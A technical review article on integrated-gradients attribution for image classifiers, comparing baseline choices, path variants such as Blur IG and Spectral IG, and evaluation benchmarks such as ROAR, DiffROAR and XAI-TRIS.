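| Baseline | What replaces a missing pixel | Pixels that score near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | That colour | Pixels of that colour |
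| Mean colour | The average colour of the data | Pixels close to the average |
| Maximum distance | Black or white, whichever is further from the pixel's value | None because of their colour alone |
| Blurred copy | A weighted average of the surroundings | Flat regions |
| Uniform noise | A random value | Different pixels in each draw |
| Gaussian noise | The pixel's own value plus noise | Different pixels in each draw |
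| Training images | The same pixel in another photograph | Pixels that happen to match |

A black image does not produce a neutral output either. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* reports that VGG19, given a black image, assigns 7.6% to "matchstick", 5.7% to "nematode" and 3% to "digital clock". A neutral output would be 0.1% for each of the 1,000 classes. The paper adjusts the black image until no class gets more than 0.36%. The result still looks black, with pixel values within about 5 of zero on a scale of 255, and for the one photograph shown, the heatmaps from the paper's own method hardly changed. A baseline can therefore produce a nearly neutral output and still cause the attribution method to miss dark pixels.

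The maximum distance baseline fixes this problem, but it can hardly represent the absence of information. For an image in pure black and white, it is the photographic negative, which contains all the same edges in reverse.

Blurring barely changes the flat regions of an image, so IG with a blurred baseline gives the inside of a plain object almost no score and favours outlines and texture. Although a blurred copy looks to most people like a picture with information removed, using it as the baseline may make IG's sparse maps even sparser on smooth objects.

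A baseline of random noise favours no particular colour, but a single draw adds noise to the map. Suppose a model averages all the pixels of a uniformly mid-grey photograph. Every pixel has the same weight, but a baseline of uniform random noise is brighter than the photograph at some pixels and darker at others, so the scores scatter on both sides of zero. The map is noisy in the strict sense, and the noise comes from the baseline rather than the network.

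### Expected Gradients

The natural remedy is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues developed, does this with baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training images:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, the program picks a random training image and a random point on the line from it to the photograph, computes the gradient there, and repeats. With 500 samples, this takes as many gradients as IG with 500 steps, but the average converges more slowly. The pixel scores add up to the class score of the photograph minus the average class score of the baselines.

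For the edge detector with uniform noise as $D$, each pixel scores 5/12. The total is 5/6 rather than 1 because the detector's average output on random pairs of pixels is 1/6. Both sides of the edge get equal credit, which they don't with a black or white baseline.

Averaging over baselines does not remove the blind spot in every model. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the formula reduces to $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average baseline value. A pixel of average colour still scores zero, as it would with the mean image as the baseline. In a nonlinear model such a pixel can get a nonzero score, because the derivative differs from one baseline to the next.

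If $D$ is Gaussian noise around the photograph, Expected Gradients resembles SmoothGrad. Both average gradients from noisy copies, but Expected Gradients multiplies each gradient by the noise, while the corresponding version of SmoothGrad multiplies it by the noisy image. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly alike, so a network can rely on one and ignore the rest. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise breaks that similarity, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The choice of multiplier matters despite the resemblance between the methods. For a linear model, Expected Gradients with this noise gives every pixel an expected score of zero, because the noise is as often positive as negative.

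*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes Expected Gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background. When training images serve as baselines, almost every background pixel differs from its replacement, so the background can receive more attribution than it would with a baseline of the same colour. Here too, however, the classifier may be using the background.

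Some newer methods use a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to build a path from noise to the photograph. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) hypothesizes that such methods gain mainly from replacing the black baseline with noise, and hardly from the elaborate path. To separate the two effects, it removes the generator, draws the baseline from a Gaussian distribution and keeps IG's straight line. One version uses a single draw with the same number of gradients as ordinary IG, and another averages over 16 draws. Most papers that propose a new path lack this kind of control.

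### The 2020 comparison of baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their candidate baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the mean or blurred them, then recorded how far the class score fell. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

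A further test removed a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be in the middle, so even a random map has its centre of mass in roughly the right place.

They did not name a best baseline. They used 500 samples throughout, which favours single baselines over distributions that need more samples. They also tried only one strength of blur and one of Gaussian noise. So the comparison is better evidence that the choice of baseline matters than that training images or uniform noise should become the standard.

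### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) start from the complaint about high-level features in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, arguing that pixels in perception tasks are "never influential by themselves" because the information almost always lies in edges, textures or frequencies. "Never" is too strong, as an example from Sturmfels and colleagues shows. They describe a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of a corner patch reveals the answer, and a network with over 99% accuracy relied heavily on that patch. A single pixel of the same brightness would carry the same information. The argument is more convincing for ordinary photographs, and it is a reason to choose a path on which edges and textures appear scale by scale.

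Instead of brightening the photograph from black, Blur IG begins with a heavily blurred copy and sharpens it. If $L(\alpha)$ is the photograph after a Gaussian blur whose width grows with $\alpha$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x)=\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial f(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial L_i(\alpha)}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The program sharpens the image in small steps and, at each step, multiplies the gradient by how much each pixel just changed. A pixel changes quickly when it differs from its surroundings at the current scale. (The rate is a quarter of the blurred image's Laplacian, a standard edge filter.) The scores therefore go to large outlines in the early steps and to fur, spikes and lettering in the late ones.

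Each stretch of the path has its own scores, which show how much evidence each scale contributed. For a steel arch bridge, most of the score accumulated while the width of the blur fell from 6 to 3 pixels, and for a Maltese dog, while it fell from 3 to 0. Xu and colleagues note that bridges and dogs fill the frame about equally in ImageNet, so size alone does not explain the difference. They infer that the network recognises the bridge from its coarse structure but needs fine detail to tell dog breeds apart.

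However, this result depends on the order in which the path restores features. Suppose the class score is $C\cdot F$, where $C$ measures a coarse outline and $F$ a fine texture, and both rise from 0 to 1. If the path completes the outline first, the texture gets the whole score, just as the last pixel to change does in a product of pixels. So when the class score depends on both a dog's outline and its fur, Blur IG can attribute the whole score to the fur. Blur IG separates scales, unlike ordinary IG, but it does not separate joint effects from individual ones.

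Blur IG in effect derives its baseline from the photograph by blurring it, although Xu and colleagues present the method as doing away with the baseline. The user still has to choose a maximum blur strong enough to destroy the information in the photograph. The paper's main argument for blurring is that, of all filters with certain natural symmetries, only the Gaussian never strengthens a bright or dark spot or creates a new one. A random baseline creates new spots, and Xu and colleagues blame these for false highlights in their map of a starfish.

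Even a path that adds no spots to the picture can pass through images that the network classifies as other objects. Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong class the network predicted before it settled on the right one, for 50 images in each of 100 classes. For a lemon, this was typically "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the IG path. In WordNet, a tree of word meanings, the wrong class was on average 8.59 steps from the right one for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. Blurring therefore gives only slightly more natural intermediate images.

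They also used AUC to measure how well the scores separated pixels that people had marked from the rest, on 9,684 ImageNet photographs and 141 retina images. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that people had marked with the share of marked pixels that the map highlights.

| Method and baseline | ImageNet, AUC | Retina, AUC | Retina, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
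| IG, random (four draws) | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, average of black and white | 0.729 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

On ImageNet, averaging the IG maps from black and white baselines gives two thirds of the improvement that Blur IG gives over IG with a black baseline. On the retina images, Blur IG has the highest AUC of the four methods but the lowest F1.

One of their examples provides evidence beyond agreement with human judgment. The network classified a container as "eggnog", and Blur IG highlighted the label, while IG highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's map, though this is a single case.

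### Spectral IG and the effect of the baseline alone

Spectral IG, a 2026 method, also moves from coarse to fine, but is mainly a remedy for noise. It keeps a fixed baseline and treats the difference between photograph and baseline as a matrix for each colour. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row:

$$x-x'=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$$

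Patterns with a large $\sigma_i$ account for most of the difference, and in photographs they tend to be broad shapes. The path brings in each pattern gradually, beginning at

$$s_i=(1-\omega)\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\Big)$$

and finishing at $s_i+\omega$. With the recommended $\omega=0.4$, the largest pattern enters over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the faintest enter over the last 40%. At $\omega=1$ everything enters together, which is ordinary IG.

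*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* includes a side experiment on baselines that is arguably its most useful result. The experiment used 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet18, and the metric was the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Black (zero) | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
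| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing only the baseline nearly doubled IG's score. With a black baseline, Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189, but with a blurred copy of the image it leads by only 0.010. Guided IG is ahead of both with the mean colour and behind both with the blurred copy. Researchers who compared these paths only from black would therefore attribute to the path an advantage that a different baseline mostly provides. Spectral IG still has a practical advantage, because its score depends least on the baseline.

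In the main comparison, across three networks and three sets of photographs, Spectral IG averaged 0.405, Blur IG 0.390 and IG 0.288. Blur IG scored highest in some of the nine combinations, including a ResNet18 on photographs of pets. Other coarse-to-fine methods were also tested in place of the singular value decomposition. Two averaged 0.335 and 0.351, but one based on cosine waves averaged 0.273, worse than ordinary IG, so a coarse-to-fine path alone does not guarantee an improvement.

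Two other settings had large effects. Explaining the class score instead of the probability lowered Spectral IG's result by 0.129 on average, more than its lead over IG. Raising $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered its result on the pet photographs with the ResNet18 from 0.518 to 0.363. The paper attributes this drop to the path becoming too similar to IG's, but IG's result there was higher, at 0.379, so something else must also be involved.

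### Path-Sampled IG

Path-Sampled IG, another 2026 proposal against noise, averages IG over many baselines that all lie on the line from the original baseline to the photograph. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* proves that no sampling is needed. If the baselines are spread evenly, the average equals a single integral in which each gradient has the weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\alpha\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

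The method takes no more computation than IG. Its scores add up to the photograph's class score minus the average class score along the path, so it does not satisfy completeness in the usual sense.

Under the paper's assumption of uncorrelated noise, the weights cut the variance of each score to a third, but they also shrink the scores. For a linear model, every score halves, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to $1/\sqrt3$, or 58%. The signal is therefore 13% weaker relative to the noise than in IG, so the rescaled heatmap would look noisier.

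Saturation is another problem for Path-Sampled IG. In Inception-v3, the method gives an average weight of only 0.14 to the stretch of the path where the model's output rises and 0.64 to the stretch where it is flat, although Miglani and colleagues found the rising stretch more informative. The experiments in the Path-Sampled IG paper could not have revealed this because they used three functions of three variables with artificial noise and no image classifier.

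### FRInGe and a neutral prediction

*FRInGe* (2026) defines missing information by the network's output instead of by a picture. Its reference is a prediction that gives all classes the same probability. The method works backwards from the photograph:

1. Take the square root of each class probability. The results form a vector of length 1, and so do the square roots for the uniform prediction. Mark evenly spaced points on the arc between the two vectors.
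2. Change the image a little so that the network's prediction moves to the next point. Limits on the step keep both the prediction and the pixels from changing too much at once, and two penalties keep the changes and the image smooth.
3. Multiply each pixel's change by its derivative, add up the products over all steps, and reverse the sign.

The reference can also be a tie between two classes, for a user who wants to know why the network chose one over the other, but it would be difficult to make a picture that represents such a tie.

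The results for Inception-v3 show several strengths and weaknesses. The magnitude score in the table measures how fast the confidence returns and whether the share regained matches the share of the map restored so far.

| Inception-v3 | IG | Expected Gradients | Blur IG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.174 | 0.240 |
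| Magnitude score, insertion (higher is better) | 0.673 | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.761 |
| Gini index | 0.624 | 0.557 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

FRInGe beats IG on all three measures of quality, but its map is the most concentrated, so it makes IG's sparsity problem worse. Expected Gradients has the most even map, but its insertion and deletion scores are within the margin of error of IG's.

Much of FRInGe's advantage comes from the smoothness penalties. On a ResNet-18, a version that followed the same kind of arc without them had an insertion score of 0.347, below IG's 0.415, while the full method reached 0.492. A likely reason is that small, speckled changes that a person would not notice can greatly alter a network's prediction. An image with an undecided prediction may therefore still contain all the visible information. Only the penalties, which are based on an assumption about photographs rather than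 on the network, force the path to remove something larger.

The path may also stop short of a uniform prediction, sometimes far short, and the scores explain the difference from the image it reaches. The limit on pixel changes usually makes the shortfall worse. The method is also slow, taking 55 seconds per image on a ResNet-18, compared with 2.9 seconds for 300-step IG. The team tuned FRInGe's settings partly on insertion and deletion scores, using some of the images it later tested, so the method's lead over IG on those measures may be somewhat inflated.

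### Better maps or different comparisons

The case that a new baseline or path repairs IG is strongest for replacing the black baseline with a blurred or coarse-to-fine start. Blur IG and Spectral IG both beat ordinary IG across several networks, and also on a test that removes no pixels and checks whether the map's brightest point lies on the object. It did for 67% of images with Spectral IG, 65% with Blur IG and 58% with IG. A shared assumption about how to remove pixels cannot explain that result, though maps score higher on this test when they agree with human judgment.

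Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and say that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two attribution methods is correct. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear what is being asked. Xu and colleagues give the example of a baboon photograph. With a greyscale copy of it as the baseline, IG highlights the pink face and rump, because only the colour differs. With a black baseline, IG emphasises the light parts, and Blur IG emphasises the outline of the head and limbs, but all three maps can be accurate for the same network.

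This view is mostly correct, but it doesn't justify every map. The scatter from a single random baseline comes from that one draw, and a user who wants a comparison with noise in general can average the maps over many draws. The geoscience paper warns that an average state, used as a baseline, may never occur in reality, and that even a path between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones, where the model's gradients may mean little. A black baseline is also unsuitable for a user who only wants to know whether the network uses the whale's black back.

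Deletion tests also need a baseline to replace the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of baseline can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. IG and Gradient×Input are optimal if the test replaces pixels with zero, while Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise.

For example, a linear model might have two input pixels with weights 1 and 3 and values 0.9 and 0.2. Setting each pixel to zero separately changes the output by 0.9 and 0.6, which are IG's scores with a black baseline. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 to each pixel instead changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, in the same 1-to-3 ratio as the gradient. IG therefore ranks the pixels correctly for setting them to zero but wrongly for adding noise, while the gradient does the reverse.

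The same overlap affects the evidence for blurring. FRInGe acknowledges that Blur IG's lead on insertion and deletion may partly reflect the blur used in those tests. Blur IG also beat IG on ROAD (0.252 against 0.151 on a ResNet18), but ROAD fills in removed pixels from the surrounding ones, much as blurring does. A fairer comparison would test several baselines with each of several ways of removing pixels. Until someone tests the 2026 methods this way, their leads over IG are best read as results for one kind of missing information.

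## Tests of whether the maps are right

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a classifier's output may drop in a deletion test merely because the altered image is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information, which the original network could not use.

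### Remove and retrain

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), adds this retraining to the deletion test:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
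4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy means a better map, because a good map should remove evidence that even a new network needs. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs. They also tested two controls that ignore the classifier, a random ranking and the Sobel filter, which marks edges.

The first check of the benchmark used artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which were informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as variables were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until 75% of the variables were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

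On the photographs, Vanilla Gradient and IG (with a black baseline and 25 steps) did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal on all three datasets, and no better than the Sobel filter. Both had seemed to work without the retraining. SmoothGrad did not help, but VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared scores did far better than random. These two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the picture.

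Other teams got similar results for IG on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result and notes that IG's axioms did not prevent it.

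### How a faithful map can fail ROAR

Similarity between neighbouring pixels can make a correct map score worse than a random one in ROAR. Suppose the pixels come in pairs with equal values, and the network uses only the left pixel of each pair. A faithful map marks all the left pixels. Removing that half of the image doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, because the network can use the right pixels instead. Removing a random half does more damage, because it removes both pixels in about a quarter of the pairs. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they tested several levels of removal. But the example shows that ROAR favours maps that cover everything any network could use, and a map of scattered, isolated pixels rarely does.

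*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) attributes another distortion to negative scores. ROAR removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest, so those with large negative scores stay until the end. A pixel on the object can have a negative score because it is even stronger evidence for another class. Suppose a pixel raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for "eagle" by 3, and the two logits were equal before. The probability of "kite" then falls from 50% to 12%, so the pixel can get a negative score even though it is evidence for "kite". Once the other evidence is gone, a new network can learn to recognise kites from such pixels.

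This would explain why the gap between the maps and the random ranking was widest at 90% removal, when only the most negative pixels remain. Consistent with this, Hooker found that squaring the scores before ranking them lifted Vanilla Gradient and IG slightly above random. Squaring does not change the order of the absolute values, so it probably helped by moving strongly negative pixels up the ranking.

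The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map traces a dog exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognise the hole. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised this objection early, and Zheng, Shirani and colleagues avoid retraining on the maps because of it in *F-Fidelity* (2024).

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) reports that both ROAR and the related ROAD test favour blurry maps. In the earlier 2021 study of CIFAR-10, the study's own method did slightly worse than two competitors with smoother maps, and caught up when the team smoothed its maps too. Blurring also pools the scores of neighbouring pixels, so a better result after blurring is not always an artefact of this bias. But a benchmark with this bias cannot reliably show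 whether a fine-grained map scores badly because it is wrong or because it is fine-grained.

### Keeping pixels and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. Keeping the pixels a good map ranks highest should preserve accuracy, and redundant copies elsewhere in the image no longer matter. To stay close to the original network, they retrain only its last layer, on 10% of the training images. They compare the result with a second run that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, where higher is better and a random ranking would score about zero.

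| Dataset and network | Vanilla Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | IG with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

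The team also ran ordinary ROAR on the same three small datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed, and every method again did worse than random. How well IG scores therefore depends heavily on the protocol, but the protocol hardly matters for Vanilla Gradient, at least for photographs, where its pixel ranking is close to random or worse under both.

IG's good results should be treated with some caution. Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that IG would beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad would beat Vanilla Gradient, and they count agreement with this order as support for their protocol. The protocol therefore cannot also be independent evidence for the theory. It also fills removed pixels with the baseline that IG uses, and Picard and colleagues showed that such a match can determine which method scores best. Hooker and colleagues had also tested keeping pixels, with full retraining,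 and found that it separated the methods poorly.

On the Swin transformer, IG's pixel ranking was barely distinguishable from a random one. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes, saturation along the path and cancellation between pixels, which can leave influential pixels with a score of zero. They think noise helps by moving the intermediate images off the straight line, so that the effects no longer cancel. The large gain from combining IG with SmoothGrad fits this explanation, but the experiment does not separate the effects of saturation and cancellation.

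Zheng and colleagues avoid retraining for each map by fine-tuning the network once, on images with randomly chosen pixels missing, so that the positions of the gaps carry no information about the class. To test a map, they delete a random selection of its high-scoring pixels, never more than the share that was missing during fine-tuning. To validate the test, they added increasing amounts of random error to a map, which gave them a series of maps whose correct order they knew. Their test recovered this order better than ROAR and plain deletion did, on images, text and time series. Plain deletion sometimes rated completely random maps above maps that agreed with the known answer. The validation assumes that the original map was good, because adding error to a wrong map need not make it worse.

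### The sanity checks with random weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced sanity checks, which test maps without deleting pixels. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects what the network has learnt should change. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

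*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) summarises the results of this and related work. Vanilla Gradient passes both checks, but IG, Gradient×Input and Guided Backprop fail them on images because their maps change little when the weights or labels are random.

With a black baseline, IG's score for each pixel is the pixel's brightness times an averaged derivative. In a random network the derivatives are meaningless, but the brightness still comes from the image, so the map can still resemble the image. For example, suppose a white digit covers 20% of a black image and the averaged derivatives are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. All the black pixels score exactly zero, so the map shows a speckled but recognisable digit. If a second network has a new set of random weights, the absolute scores of the two networks'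 maps have a correlation of 0.58, although their weights are unrelated. Without the multiplication by brightness, the correlation would be zero.

The correlation in this example is also zero with signed scores. The failure therefore comes partly from displaying absolute values, and it doesn't prove that IG's scores don't depend on the weights. Still, a clearly visible digit in an IG heatmap is not evidence that the network has detected it.

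Passing the checks is weak evidence that a map is right, because a map of random numbers computed from the weights would pass too. Vanilla Gradient passes, yet on ROAR it ranks pixels about as badly as chance. However, its noise does not seem to be left over from the random initial weights. Shah and colleagues compared the derivatives before and after training on four datasets and found that those after training were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with those before.

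### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues wanted to test the assumption on which people rely when they read a Vanilla Gradient map, that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. ROAR examines only the top of the ranking, so they compared both ends. They trained one network on images that keep only the top $k$ per cent of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$ per cent, with all other pixels set to zero:

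$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A positive value supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average. The pixels were ranked by the absolute size of the derivative, so the problem with negative scores does not arise.

The assumption held for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, the result was about the same as for a random ranking. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels, so the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful for classification than those with the largest. DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for three other architectures when the images kept 20% of their pixels.

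Adversarially trained networks gave very different results. During adversarial training, a program alters each image slightly to mislead the network as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Their DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets and rose to about 15 points on the three additional architectures. On the house numbers, one of them reached a difference of roughly 40 points with only 5% of the pixels kept.

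Like ROAR, DiffROAR retrains the network, and the retrained network may rely on different features from the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite evidence that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features. They also tried DiffROAR without retraining, but the results were inconsistent across architectures. So they built images in which they knew where the evidence was.

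### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions.

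Vanilla Gradient nevertheless marked both blocks for a ResNet-18 and for a simpler network without convolutions. IG, SmoothGrad and a method that hides small patches did the same. For adversarially trained networks, the maps marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where evidence could appear in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by training networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. The gradient, IG and SmoothGrad then marked only the digit.

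The leaked scores may correctly measure the classifier's sensitivity. If digits can appear in either block, faint strokes in the block without the digit may change the class score, and a derivative measures the effect of such small changes. But the scores would mislead a user who wants to know which part of this image led to the decision. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the marks on the square as reflecting hypothetical changes.

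They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, where each image is a row of $d$ blocks and the signal is in one of the first $d/2$. A very wide network with one hidden layer and the largest possible safety margin can have derivatives of equal size in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the others. Its gradient then shows which blocks can hold the signal, but not which one holds it in a given image. A trained network of 10,000 units behaved the same way on rows of ten numbers.

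The proof does not apply to IG. In the noise-free version of the task, every number except the signal is zero, so with a baseline of zero only the signal changes along the path, and IG gives it the whole score. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative block contains a drawn square that also changes along the path, and in the experiment IG gave some of the score to that block. IG's success in the simplified task would therefore depend on the empty background. Blanking the square did not change the predicted class, but Shah and colleagues do not report that the class score also stayed the same, so some of IG's score on the square may reflect a real effect too small to change the prediction.

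### Planted shapes in XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) also inserts the features that determine the class, but in a wider range of tasks. Its images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T or an L made of four square blocks, as in the game Tetris. In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. Another task multiplies the shapes into the background instead of adding them, and a third places them at random positions and angles.

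The XOR task is the most relevant to joint effects. Every image contains both shapes, and each shape is either brighter or darker than the background. The image belongs to one class if both shapes are brighter or both are darker, and to the other class if they differ. Neither shape alone provides any information about the class. The networks reached accuracies of at least 99.9% on this task.

A map can locate both shapes without showing that they work together. IG would mark the same two places if the shapes contributed separately, just as it can produce the same map for the product of two inputs and for their average. XAI-TRIS therefore tests whether a method finds the shapes in a combination, not whether a user could tell from the map that they work in combination.

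The team compared sixteen methods, including Vanilla Gradient and IG, with four maps that don't use the network: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself. They measured how far a map's total score would have to move to match the planted shapes, and what share of the score lay on those shapes. In the XOR task, the two shapes cover about an eighth of the image, so a uniform map would put about an eighth of its score on them.

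The backgrounds made a large difference. Many methods did reasonably well when the noise was independent at each pixel, but most maps got worse when the team smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels were correlated. On these smooth backgrounds, the Laplace filter, which marks edges, beat nearly all of the sixteen methods in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes.

That comparison is less damaging to the methods than it sounds, because a smooth background contains few edges. Almost every sharp edge belongs to a planted shape, so an edge filter can easily find the shapes whatever the network does. Clark and colleagues also advise caution about the task with moving shapes, where the shapes had to be very conspicuous before the networks could solve it. The result is still a good reason to include an edge filter in any comparison that scores maps by their overlap with an object.

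No method was best throughout, and in most settings IG scored much like the others. When the shapes moved, maps of the convolutional network marked them much better than maps of the fully connected one, even though both networks classified accurately. Most methods beat the four controls in most settings, measured by how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay on the shapes. PatternNet, a method that estimates which input patterns excite each unit, did best on the XOR task with the fully connected network. Clark and colleagues attribute this to PatternNet reproducing the shapes of both classes, which helps only when both are present.

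### PatternLocal

A plausible cause of the poorer results on smooth backgrounds is that when the noise under a shape resembles the noise beside it, a network can estimate the background from the neighbouring pixels and subtract it. Those pixels, which statisticians call suppressor variables, then influence the prediction although they contain no part of the shape. Clark and colleagues count any score on them as an error.

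Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example that combines a suppressor with an XOR task. Two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class, which depends on whether their product is positive or negative. The network receives them mixed with a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

The third input contains only the disturbance. The best classifier uses it to remove the disturbance from the other two, by computing $f=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)=s_1s_2$. With $s_1=1$, $s_2=2$ and $d=3$, the inputs are $(4,-1,3)$ and the classifier's score is 2. Vanilla Gradient gives $(2,1,-1)$, and IG with a baseline of zero gives $(4,-0.5,-1.5)$. Both give $x_3$ a substantial attribution.

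Their method, PatternLocal, gives it zero. It begins with a simple linear model of the network near the image, with weights $w$. Such a model can come from the gradient or from LIME, a method that hides parts of the image at random and fits a line to the outputs. PatternLocal then looks at similar training images and measures how strongly each input varies together with the linear model's output $\tilde y=w^\top x$:

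$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

In the example, the covariance for $x_3$ is the variance of the disturbance times $w_1-w_2+w_3$. With the gradient as weights, this is $2-1-1=0$, and it is also zero at every other input, so PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $(2,1,0)$. The exact zero is an idealisation because the calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, and restricting it to similar images generally changes them. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, the score for $x_3$ was almost zero.

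On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task, and its lead over LIME grew as the background noise became more correlated. When the shapes moved over a smooth background, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters.

The team's second dataset consists of brain scans with three to five artificial lesions, and the class depends on whether the lesions are compact or irregular. The table shows how far the score would have to move to match the lesions and what share of the score is outside them. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

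| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
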